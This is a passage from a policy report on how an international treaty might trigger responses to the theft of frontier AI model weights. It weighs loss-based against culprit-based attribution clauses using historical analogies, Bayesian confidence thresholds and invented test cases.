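Something similar could happen after a theft of weights. The victim's government might find the copy, let the thief know, and perhaps extract a private promise to keep the model off public networks, without either government announcing anything. The Geneva meeting suggests that the United States and China can communicate in this way. If Carson is right, a trigger that made the case public might cause the confrontation it was meant to prevent.

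This is a serious objection to automatic publicity, but less so to the trigger itself. In Korea, the main fact hidden from other countries was who was fighting. But a stolen model with its safeguards removed could harm hospitals and banks in countries that had no part in the bargain, and their governments would have no chance to prepare. A promise to keep the copy contained is also difficult to check, and the thief's own security may be poor enough for someone else to steal the copy. Drafters could partly address the objection by making the first notice confidential among the parties, although the more governments receive it, the less likely it is to stay secret.

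Justin Canfil (2022) argues in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* that states may no longer gain much by hiring outside hackers for cyber operations. The usual explanation for the practice is that it lets a state credibly deny involvement, but Canfil argues that victims are often willing to blame the suspected sponsor even without conclusive proof of its role. American accusations give this some support, since Washington has repeatedly held China responsible for the work of contractors.

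Carson and Canfil disagree less than they seem to. Canfil examines whether a denial protects the accused state from blame. In Carson's cases the rival already knows the truth, and silence matters because it spares both sides everyone else's reaction. A denial that nobody believes can still be useful if it gives the victim's government an excuse not to retaliate.

Canfil's doubts also have less force under a treaty than in ordinary diplomacy, where a foreign minister can blame a sponsor on strong suspicion. If the trigger requires a panel to find with high confidence that a state directed the hackers, using a contractor would still give the state real protection.

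### Four combinations of admission and denial

In the table below, "denial" includes silence, which a victim is more likely to choose than an explicit denial. "Accused" means any state, company or criminal group suspected of the theft.

| Victim | Accused | How it could come about | What a trigger sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits | Admits | The accused caused the loss by accident, or the evidence is overwhelming. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this in July 2026, though no weights were involved. | A loss and a culprit, once examiners have compared both sides' records and ruled out a false confession |
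| Admits | Denies | The usual dispute between states. The victim may also be mistaken or lying. | A loss, if the custodian's records support it, and a disputed culprit |
| Denies | Admits | A criminal group offers the weights for sale while the company calls them fake, or a defector describes the theft. | A claimed culprit without an admitted loss. Examiners can test a sample against the hashes that the custodian deposited. |
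| Denies | Denies | The company fears for its business, or two governments have tacitly agreed to keep quiet. | Nothing, unless an employee, a third state or a copy found elsewhere exposes the theft |

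## Whether the trigger needs a named culprit

Whether the trigger needs a named culprit depends on what the parties have promised to do. Some responses are useful whoever has the weights, but others do serious harm if they are directed at the wrong country. A treaty that requires a named culprit may never be triggered, because the victim may hide the theft and the accused will almost certainly deny it.

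Let B be the good that a response does when it is justified and C the harm it does when it is not. A warning about lost weights is worth sending when

P(the weights are gone) × B > P(they are not) × C

and sanctions on state X are worth imposing when

P(X took the weights) × B > P(X did not) × C

The decision to issue a warning does not depend on who stole the weights, but the decision to impose sanctions does. Suppose investigators are 90 percent sure that the weights were stolen and 60 percent sure that state X took them. If a false alarm does as much harm as a justified warning does good, a warning requires only more than 50 percent confidence in the theft, so they should send it at once. If punishing an innocent state does three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, sanctions should wait until confidence in X's guilt passes 75 percent, which may take months or never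 happen.

### What the parties can do without a name

The response to the SolarWinds intrusion began before the US government had formally named a culprit. On 13 December 2020 FireEye published technical signs of the intrusion so that other organisations could search their own networks. It called the intruders only UNC2452, a label for an uncategorised group. That night the US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected software. The US government formally blamed Russia 123 days later. About 18,000 customers had installed the tampered update, and they needed the technical signs more urgently than the intruder's identity.

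An intruder who stole one company's weights has probably tried its competitors too, perhaps through the same supplier or software flaw. If the custodian shares the intruder's methods within a day, other developers can search their logs before the logs are deleted, change their keys and lower their limits on outbound data. Governments can warn hospitals and banks about the kinds of attack the stolen model is good at. Cloud companies can look for the stolen copy among their customers, and examiners can try one of the custodian's sealed batches of secret prompts on new public models.

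None of this can wait for an accusation. In the earlier example based on SolarWinds, the accusation came 130 days after the custodian discovered the intrusion.

Knowing the culprit would still improve the warning. A criminal gang is likely to use the model for extortion, and hospitals should prepare for that. A spy service may prefer to search quietly for software flaws. But the first notice can cover both possibilities, and the custodian's government can narrow it later.

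### The nuclear accident convention

Governments have already accepted a duty to give notice of nuclear accidents even when no one has been found at fault. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted its *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), which came into force a month later.

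The duty arises when a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur" and may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the states that may be affected, telling them what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply whatever details it has, including the accident's "assumed or established cause", and add to them as it learns more. Nothing in the text makes the duty depend on who was to blame, so it applies equally to sabotage and to an engineer's carelessness.

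Much of this would carry over to model weights. The custodian's government would report which model's weights had got out, when this probably happened, how it happened as far as anyone knew, and what the model can do. The convention lets states report lesser accidents voluntarily, and a treaty on weights could do the same for confirmed access that falls short of a loss. The convention also requires each party to name a contact point that is always available, and lets states supply information in confidence.

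The convention's weakness became clear in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. French analysts traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. The IAEA asked European governments whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. A 2019 study by Olivier Masson and colleagues pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

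The ruthenium levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia might have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad and that the duty to report it never arose. A reluctant government can make this argument if it judges for itself whether the threshold has been met, which is a reason to settle beforehand, in a confidential register, which models qualify. A register would not help other states detect a theft, however. Russia's silence could not hide the release because anyone with an air filter could detect the ruthenium. Stolen weights leave no such trace, so a treaty would have to rely on inspections and on employees who are willing to talk.

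### Objections to acting on the loss alone

Critics of a loss-based trigger focus mainly on one possible response, a joint pause in training new models. A state that was behind and wanted a pause could get one by stealing weights. Suppose the victim was seven months ahead of the thief, the gap that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes between the United States and China. Once the thief has the copy running, the gap in available models disappears. If everyone then stops training for six months, the thief stays level and can study the model during the pause, while the victim loses six months in which it could have started to regain its lead.

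This objection is convincing, and it counts more against the pause than against the trigger. A pause in training does nothing about a copy that already exists. At most, it limits what the thief builds next, and only if the thief obeys it. Drafters who still want a pause could let each developer resume training as soon as examiners approve its security, starting with the developer whose weights were stolen.

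The pause would also need a way to end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He adds that even an unambiguous condition can fail if there is no evidence that all the signatories trust. A pause that lasts until the thief deletes the copy would have this problem, because nobody can prove that a file no longer exists. A fixed end date avoids it, but developers may spend the pause preparing to train as soon as it expires.

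A government might also falsely report that its own developer's model was stolen, when the copy was really on a military server or nothing had left. If the agreed response is a warning and a search of logs, a false report would gain the government little beyond access to other developers' security reports, and even a modest chance of exposure should deter it. If the response is a joint pause, a country that had fallen behind could use a false report to stop everyone else. If a government secretly gives the weights to an ally and reports a theft, the warning is still useful because the ally does have a copy.

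A notice to every party may also reach the thief, who could then destroy evidence or rush to take more if still inside the network. The custodian should therefore have a short, fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, to remove the intruder before the full notice goes out. The first notice can leave out how investigators found the intrusion. Delaying the notice protects less once the thief has the weights.

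Others may object that deterrence requires naming the culprit, because a thief who expects only a general alarm has little to fear. In *Stateless Attribution*, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) call persuasive attribution necessary for publicly holding attackers accountable, but they concede that it may not be enough, particularly if the attackers do not care who knows. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor group for the DMM Bitcoin and Bybit thefts, yet by its own account the same group later carried out the much larger Binance theft in October 2026. This is only weak evidence against naming, because North Korea already faces heavy sanctions and has less to lose than most states, and nobody can count the attacks that fear of exposure prevented.

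A loss-based trigger still allows a later accusation, and may help one, because examiners who arrive within a day can preserve logs that the accusation will need. The main danger is political, because governments that have sent a notice and held a meeting may feel they have done enough and stop looking for the culprit. A treaty could guard against this by requiring the examiners to report on attribution by a fixed date, even if they have not identified the culprit.

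Finally, a general alarm can reduce what the thief gains from the copy, even though a response with no target may be too weak to matter. Neither an alarm nor sanctions would take the model away from a state that has it. But if the model is good at finding software flaws, and defenders use the custodian's copy to find and fix the same flaws first, the stolen copy becomes less useful for attack.

### Separate inquiries in Syria

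In Syria, confirming chemical attacks and identifying the attackers were assigned to separate bodies. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but the mission had no authority to say who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible in cases where the mission had found that use was likely or certain.

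The division worked for two years. After an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, the fact-finding mission took 86 days to conclude that people there had been exposed to sarin, a nerve agent. The joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government on 26 October, 205 days after the attack. Two days earlier, Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew it in November, so the mechanism closed.

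The fact-finding mission continued because its mandate came from the OPCW and did not depend on anyone being willing to have a culprit named. In March 2019 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma in April 2018. By then, OPCW members had voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits itself, and Russia could not veto that decision. The new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for Douma in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

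| Attack | Finding that somebody used a chemical weapon | Finding of who did |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | 86 days | 205 days |
| Douma, April 2018 | About 11 months | About 58 months |

If one body under the Security Council had held both mandates, the vetoes would have ended both inquiries. A treaty on model weights should also set separate mandates and budgets for confirming a theft and for determining who was responsible, and it should give the second task to a panel that no single state can shut down.

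Separating "whether" from "who" did not keep the first inquiry out of politics. Russia attacked the Douma findings too, and two former OPCW inspectors publicly disputed them. Part of the reason is that establishing what happened sometimes reveals who did it. Investigators had found gas cylinders that seemed to have fallen from the air, and only the government's side had aircraft over Douma. A stolen model could raise the same problem. If examiners confirm the loss by finding the copy in a state's laboratory, they also identify that state as a suspect, even if they did not intend to.

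Powerful governments did not wait for either inquiry. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A week after the Douma attack, it struck Syria again with Britain and France, before inspectors had reached the site. A formal standard of attribution restrains states that have agreed to act together, but it may do little to restrain a state that has already decided to act.

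### What insurers learned from naming states

Insurance contracts also have triggers, since an agreed event obliges the insurer to pay or excuses it from paying. Many exclude acts of war, so after a large cyberattack the insurer and the policyholder can disagree about whether a state was behind it.

The NotPetya malware reached the American drug company Merck on 27 June 2017 and infected more than 40,000 of its machines. Merck put its losses at over $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Merck's insurance policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers invoked this exclusion in March 2018, a month after the American and British governments blamed Russia for the attack. Their consultant concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf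 of Russia had very likely carried it out.

Merck disputed the attribution of the attack, but the trial court did not need to decide it, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's opinion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), because the judge held in December 2021 that the war exclusion covered only traditional forms of warfare. The appeal court agreed in May 2023, with about $699 million still in dispute. Zywave Front Page News reports that the two sides settled shortly before a hearing in the state's supreme court, set for 4 January 2024. By then, six and a half years had passed since the attack, and no court had ruled on who was responsible.

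The case is therefore poor evidence that attribution itself is slow to prove in court. It shows that a clause about a culprit usually contains a second disputed term, for the kind of act the culprit must have committed. If a treaty applied to "hostile theft by a state", an accused government's lawyers could dispute both "hostile" and "state".

Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, responded in 2022 by requiring its insurers to exclude some state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies. The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for its underwriters, had already drafted model wordings. In the original 2021 version of one, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing an attack was whether the government of the country containing the affected computers blamed another state. The insurer had to prove that the exclusion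 applied, but if the evidence reasonably pointed to a state, it could withhold payment while that government decided. A policyholder could be short of money for months because of a decision that neither side controlled. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* describes the resulting conflict between slow attribution and losses that build up quickly.

The association later made the test less reliant on official accusations. Under its revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the insurer and policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's statement. According to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*, another set of versions leaves out the attribution process. The clauses still depend on whether a state was involved.

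By May 2024, Lloyd's had sorted the market's wordings into seven types. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) lists one that relies partly on events that are easier to observe than how badly an attack has damaged a country, such as whether the country has responded with force. Treaty drafters could do the same, because it is easier to establish that examiners found the intruder's tools on the weight server than that a serious attack occurred.

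Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses once the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism. At first, the attackers had to be acting for a foreign person or interest. Congress removed that requirement in 2007 so that the scheme could cover domestic attackers, and so that insurers could find out whether the government would share their losses without anyone having to trace a bomber's foreign connections first.

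Officials could still fail to certify an attack. After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, President Barack Obama called the attack terrorism within a day, and the police identified the bombers within four days. The Treasury never certified it. The likely reason is that the law bars certification when property and casualty losses are $5 million or less, and insured losses of that kind were probably below the limit. But the law set no deadline for a decision, and some businesses had bought cover that paid only for certified acts. In 2015 Congress told the Treasury to write rules with a timetable. A treaty should set a deadline for its examiners from the start and specify what happens if they miss it.

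### Why nobody has built an attribution body

If governments' accusations are slow and suspect, an independent organisation might make better ones. Davis and colleagues designed one in a 2017 RAND study that Microsoft funded. Their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research organisations around the world. Small teams would investigate at the victim's request, and other members would look for faults in their conclusions. The consortium would publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any dissenting opinion, but would not recommend punishment.

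States could volunteer information to the consortium but could not be members. Davis and colleagues feared that governments would rely on evidence they refused to publish, shape findings to suit themselves, and steer the consortium away from cases that exposed their own hacking. They accepted that some attacks would be impossible to attribute without secret intelligence.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had proposed a council of states in 2014, and Microsoft an organisation of public and private experts in 2016. None of the three proposed bodies exists. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, ran workshops with officials, lawyers and technical experts to find out why. The main reason was that the states with the most cyber capability did not want such a body. They could already investigate for themselves, work with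 allies and retaliate. Some also preferred to leave the law and the facts ambiguous, because clarifying them would limit their freedom to act.

The participants also found faults in each design. They thought the Atlantic Council's version lacked detail and was open to political pressure, and some people were suspicious of Microsoft's because of a large company's role in it. RAND's gave governments little influence over a body that would accuse them. In 2019 Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up the CyberPeace Institute, but Shany and Schmitt describe it as helping others to attribute attacks more than attributing them itself.

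Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, reviewed the United Nations working group on cyber security that met from 2021 to 2025 and found that attribution "remained divisive". Cuba and Nicaragua proposed a multilateral attribution mechanism. Russia and Iran wanted technical evidence behind every accusation, while Australia, Denmark and France maintained that international law does not oblige a state to publish any. Despite this disagreement, the group created a global directory of contact points, which The Strategist calls "essentially an emergency phonebook for states". A notice that weights have been stolen needs little more than such a directory to reach other governments.

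RAND's consortium would need changes before it could serve an emergency trigger. It investigates only when the victim asks, so it would not examine a theft that the developer hid, and it could decline a case for lack of time or money. Its methods would be much better suited to establishing whether weights were taken than who took them. Examiners can settle most of the first question from the custodian's logs, hardware and deposited hashes, without intercepted messages or informants.

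A body that only confirmed thefts, without naming the culprit, would also threaten powerful states less, because it would accuse nobody and leave them free to decide how to respond. They might still refuse to let foreigners into their leading laboratories. Countries without frontier developers are its most likely supporters, since they would receive the warnings and have few other ways to learn of a theft. Shany and Schmitt found a similar divide over attribution, with less capable countries more open to an international body.

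### Sorting the responses

"Culprit" can mean several different things, and the responses differ in which of them they require.

| Response | What it requires beyond proof of loss | Harm if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nothing | A false alarm and some embarrassment |
| Tighter security at other developers | Nothing, though the intruder's methods help | Slower work for a few weeks |
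| Monitoring of large computing centres | Nothing, though a suspect narrows the search | Cost, and some loss of commercial privacy |
| Joint pause in training | Nothing in order to start, but who gains depends on who the thief is | Months of lost work for everyone |
| Sanctions | A named person, organisation or state | An innocent party suffers, and may retaliate |
| Countermeasures | A state that is legally responsible | The state that takes them breaks the law itself |
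| Sabotage | The location of the copy, or of the thief's computers | An attack on an innocent country |

Cloud companies and governments can monitor computing centres without naming a culprit, but this is better at making large-scale use harder than at finding the first copy. They could look for customers who suddenly rent thousands of chips, or for new data centres without a clear owner. They would probably miss a thief running one copy on twenty chips of its own. If the thief is a state, its government would also be in charge of the monitoring at home.

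Sanctions can be imposed without blaming a state. The European Union imposes cyber sanctions on listed people and organisations, and treats attributing responsibility to a foreign state as a separate political decision for its members, as Shany and Schmitt note. A treaty could likewise allow sanctions on a hacking contractor as soon as examiners identify it, and leave the decision about its government for later. The EU's rules do not specify how much evidence a listing needs, though its courts can review listings, so a treaty should set that standard itself.

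Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, such as suspending a trade agreement, but that a wronged state may take against the state responsible. They therefore require a breach that is attributed to a state. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by Chinese and European experts, agrees that only legal attribution, as opposed to political or technical attribution, can establish a wrongful act. At the UN talks, China suggested that even discussing countermeasures was premature while attribution remained unsettled. China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that promised countermeasures without defining attribution.

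The best-known proposal for a response aimed at a specific target centres on sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will accept a rival with vastly more capable AI, and that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". If every government expects this, none has much reason to race for a monopoly. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The possible means range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

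This proposal is best suited to huge training projects, which need buildings and power lines that a rival can see. It fits theft awkwardly because a stolen copy could run in a few racks anywhere. The victim could attack the thief's large data centres to prevent further training of the model, but it would first have to identify the thief correctly, and a mistake could start a war with an innocent country.

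The main criticism of MAIM is that sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other interference, leaving deterrence to rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, a "dangerously unstable situation". A loss-based trigger might hasten this, since it would first make every developer tighten its security. Limits on outbound data do little to stop saboteurs, but stricter control of staff and suppliers would obstruct them as well as thieves.

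A treaty is unlikely to list sabotage among its agreed responses, but it could still affect whether a government resorts to sabotage. A leader under pressure to strike could point to examiners already working to identify the culprit as a reason to wait. The American strike on Syria three days after the Khan Shaykhun chemical attack suggests that this restraint would be weak, especially if the leader believed the thief was about to gain a decisive lead.

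## Three trigger clauses tested on the same cases

The closest governments have come to agreeing on a trigger is a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents, which they announced on 25 September 2026 at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The announcement set no condition for using the channel, so most of a trigger clause still has to be drafted.

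### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty.

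The White House then announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese text, published a day later, has "AI incidents" instead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. The governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

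These differences are harmless in a statement of good intentions, but in a binding clause they could let a government argue that "SI" covers only the most advanced systems, or that the deadline had passed on 1 November. Another agreement from the same summit partly overlaps with this one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. An AI incident on a military network might belong to either channel.

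In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On a literal reading, the United States could report the theft of American weights, but China would not have to report that a Chinese laboratory had received them, because the model would not be Chinese.

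EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly what makes an incident serious enough to report, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. An alert naming a model, a date and a method of entry might qualify, although a developer may consider even the existence of an unreleased model sensitive.

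It is unclear whether the November talks took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

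The lack of a public announcement does not mean the governments cancelled the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry waited until 19 November to announce that a new US-China trade board had met by video on the 13th. The ministry said in September that the AI dialogue had held its first session during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

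Even a complete agreement between the two countries would leave every other country without a warning. China may be open to a wider arrangement, since its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### How sure the examiners need to be

Suppose examiners start from a 1 percent chance that somebody has stolen a particular model's weights in the past year. They then learn that someone opened a decoy file and that, on the same night, 250 gigabytes left the weight server for no known reason. They judge this combination 50 times likelier if there was a theft than if there was not. Bayes' rule gives

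odds of theft = 1/99 × 50 = 50/99

probability of theft = 50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34 percent

If thieves have stolen 100 of 10,000 models and the evidence turns up in half of those thefts, that makes 50 cases. If it also turns up for 1 percent of the other 9,900 models, that makes 99 more. Only 50 of the 149 models with this evidence have been stolen. Theft is still less likely than not, even with evidence that sounds damning, because thefts are rare.

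Whether 34 percent is enough depends on the response. Let p be the probability of a real theft, F the cost of firing the trigger wrongly and M the cost of failing to fire it on a real theft. As with the warnings and sanctions in the previous section, the parties should fire when the expected cost of not firing is greater than that of firing:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

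For a confidential alert, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm and a missed theft 9, so the threshold is 10 percent. For a severe response, such as cutting a country off from advanced chips, a false alarm might do 9 units of harm and a missed theft 1, so the threshold is 90 percent.

So at 34 percent, the examiners should send the alert but withhold the sanctions. A clause with only one threshold would get one of these decisions wrong. Starting from a probability of 1 percent, reaching the 10 percent threshold for the alert requires evidence 11 times as likely if theft occurred as if it didn't, and reaching the 90 percent threshold for sanctions requires a ratio of 891.

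Evidence that strong usually has to come from several sources. If a disk image from the server then shows pieces of the weight file in a folder where they don't belong, and this too is 50 times more likely if the weights were stolen, the odds become 2,500 to 99 and the probability about 96 percent. That probability would be too high if one careless engineer could have caused both findings.

For sanctions, p has to be the probability that the accused state stole the weights, which is lower than the probability that anyone did. If examiners are 96 percent sure of the theft and 80 percent sure that state X was responsible if it happened, the chance that X stole the weights is 0.96 × 0.80, or about 77 percent. That falls short of 90 percent.

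### The three clauses

The clauses below use the definitions of loss of control and theft from earlier in the report, and apply only to models on the confidential register. A custodian, a government or an employee can make a report, and the custodian must then give the examiners access to its systems within a day. The examiners decide whether the weights have gone, and a separate panel decides who took them. All the numbers are placeholders.

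> *Culprit-based clause.* If the panel is at least 90 percent sure that a particular state stole a registered model's weights, the parties will share the intruder's methods and stop selling advanced AI chips to that state. The panel must decide within 180 days of a report, or the case closes. The chip ban ends after two years unless the parties renew it.

> *Loss-based clause.* If the examiners are at least 90 percent sure that a registered model's weights are outside its custodian's control, the custodian's government will tell every party within 48 hours. All developers of registered models will then search their logs for the same intruder and tighten their security. The examiners must decide within 14 days of a report, or publish the grade of loss they have reached. The measures end after 90 days unless the examiners renew them.

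> *Two-stage clause.* In the first stage, if the examiner on duty puts the chance of such a loss above 10 percent, the custodian's government will alert the other parties in confidence within 48 hours, and developers will search their logs. The examiner must decide within three days of a report, or the alert goes out anyway. The alert ends after 30 days unless the examiners renew it. In the second stage, if the panel is at least 90 percent sure that a particular state stole the weights, the parties will stop selling advanced AI chips to that state. The panel must decide within 180 days of a report, or the case closes. The chip ban ends after two years unless the parties renew it.

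The 180-day limit is longer than the 131-day median for past accusations. Without a limit, an accused state could face an open charge for years. The three-day rule in the two-stage clause is stricter because a custodian might otherwise prevent an alert by keeping the examiner waiting for passwords.

The loss-based clause and the first stage apply whether or not anyone is at fault, as does the nuclear accident convention. The other provisions cover only states, so a theft by a criminal gang would not trigger the culprit-based clause as written, although drafters could add sanctions against named people and organisations.

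### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented. They all begin with the same evidence, because a trigger clause has to work before anyone knows which kind of case they are facing.

- **Prompt report.** State X's intelligence service steals the weights, and the custodian reports the signs as soon as it sees them.
- **Concealed theft.** State X steals the weights in the same way, but the custodian hides it.
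- **False alarm.** Nobody has stolen anything. The transfer was a backup of test results, and the company's own security testers opened the decoy.
- **Staged loss.** The custodian and its government copy the weights to a foreign server that the government secretly rents. They plant malware associated with a rival, state Y, and report a theft.

Day 0 is the night of the transfer.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
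| 0 | In all four cases, 250 gigabytes leave the weight server. |
| 14 | In the two real thefts, state X has the model running. |
| 30 | The custodian sees the transfer and the opened decoy, or in the staged loss pretends to discover them. It reports them in every case except the concealed theft. |
| 31 | In the three reported cases, the examiner on duty puts the chance of a loss at 34 percent. |
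| 35 | False alarm: the examiners find the innocent explanation. |
| 37 | Prompt report and staged loss: a disk image contains pieces of the weight file, which raises the chance to 96 percent. |
| 40 | Concealed theft: managers delete the traffic records. |
| 160 | Prompt report: the panel becomes 90 percent sure that state X stole the weights. |
| 200 | Concealed theft: an employee goes to the examiners. |
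| 201 | Concealed theft: the examiner on duty puts the chance of a loss at 40 percent. |
| 210 | Staged loss: the panel runs out of time, only 60 percent sure that state Y did it. |
| 214 | Concealed theft: the examiners run out of time, 60 percent sure of a loss. |
| 380 | Concealed theft: the panel runs out of time without naming anyone. |

The clauses fire on these days:

| Case | Culprit-based | Loss-based | Two-stage |
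|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt report | Day 160 | Day 37 | First stage on day 31, second on day 160 |
| Concealed theft | Never | Never | First stage on day 201, second never |
| False alarm | Never | Never | First stage on day 31, wrongly; second never |
| Staged loss | Never | Day 37, wrongly | First stage on day 31, wrongly; second never |

After the prompt report, other developers start searching their logs 129 days earlier under the two-stage clause than under the culprit-based one. If the panel had needed 181 days, the case would have closed under the culprit-based clause and they would have received nothing. Four of the ten past accusations in the earlier table took longer than 181 days. The two-stage clause starts the search only six days before the loss-based clause does, which matters mainly if the intruder is still inside another developer's network. No clause is triggered before state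 X has the model running, because the custodian notices nothing until day 30.

When the custodian conceals the theft, none of the three clauses has any effect for 200 days, and that would continue if the employee said nothing. Because the records were deleted, the examiners' confidence then stays at 60 percent, so a custodian that destroyed evidence fares better under the loss-based clause than one that reported honestly. Drafters could lower the standard to 50 percent when examiners can show, from the deposited hashes and staff accounts, that the custodian deleted its own logs. The lower standard should not apply if an intruder might have deleted them.

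In the false alarm case, only the two-stage clause fires, because it acts on weak evidence, and developers spend a few days searching for an intruder who does not exist. In the example of 10,000 models, this evidence appeared each year for about 1 percent of the models that had not been stolen. With 50 models on the register, that means about one false alert every two years, which governments could probably tolerate. But weaker evidence can also pass the 10 percent threshold, and it may be much more common.

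Too many false alerts would also raise the right threshold. If they led half the recipients to ignore alerts, each alert would prevent only half as much harm. M would fall from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold would rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

The staged loss fools the examiners because the transfer really happened and the logs match their deposited hashes. The custodian agreed to the copy, so under the definition there has been no loss of control, but the examiners cannot see that agreement. The damage is limited because the alert accuses nobody and the loss-based measures end on day 127 unless the examiners renew them. The government that staged the loss also has to let examiners into its developer's systems.

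State Y escapes the chip ban only because a separate team shows that anyone could have copied the planted malware from published reports, which keeps the panel at 60 percent. Without this check, the panel might reach 90 percent and punish an innocent country, which was the purpose of the fraud. Both clauses with a chip ban therefore give a government more reason to stage a loss than the loss-based clause does.

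The two-stage clause does best overall in these cases, but the cases test the drafting and don't show how governments would behave. Different dates would change the ranking. If the disk image had turned up on day 31, the loss-based clause would have been just as fast and would still have avoided the false alarm.

### How rivals could disagree about the numbers

Two governments can accept the same formula and the same logs and still disagree about whether to activate the trigger, because they may start from different priors. A government that thinks its rival steals constantly might start with a 5 percent probability of theft, and the rival's ally with 0.1 percent. Evidence 50 times more likely if theft occurred than if it didn't would raise those estimates to 72 percent and 5 percent. Only the first passes the threshold for even a confidential alert.

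They may also disagree about the strength of the evidence. An accused state could argue that unexplained transfers happen all the time, and that the evidence is only 5 times more likely if there was a theft than if there wasn't. If the initial probability of theft was 1 percent, that evidence raises it to about 5 percent.

The choice of F and M is more political. A country with no AI industry loses little from a false alert and may fear what a stolen model could do to its hospitals. It might set F at 1 and M at 19, for a threshold of 5 percent. The government of a country with a leading developer may worry that examiners will see trade secrets. If it set F at 6 and M at 4, its threshold would be 60 percent.

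American officials have indicated how they weigh these costs. Bessent argued on 20 November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. If China stole an American model, Washington would therefore probably count a lost lead as a large part of M, while Beijing might not count it as a cost at all. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests a high F for any response that would slow American developers.

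The parties could reduce these disputes by agreeing on the prior, F and M in an annex before any case arises, when no government knows whether it will be the victim or the accused. The bargaining would not be neutral, because states with leading developers can guess that they are more likely to be victims, but it should be easier than bargaining during an emergency. The parties would need to review the annex every year, since one confirmed theft ought to raise the prior for everyone.

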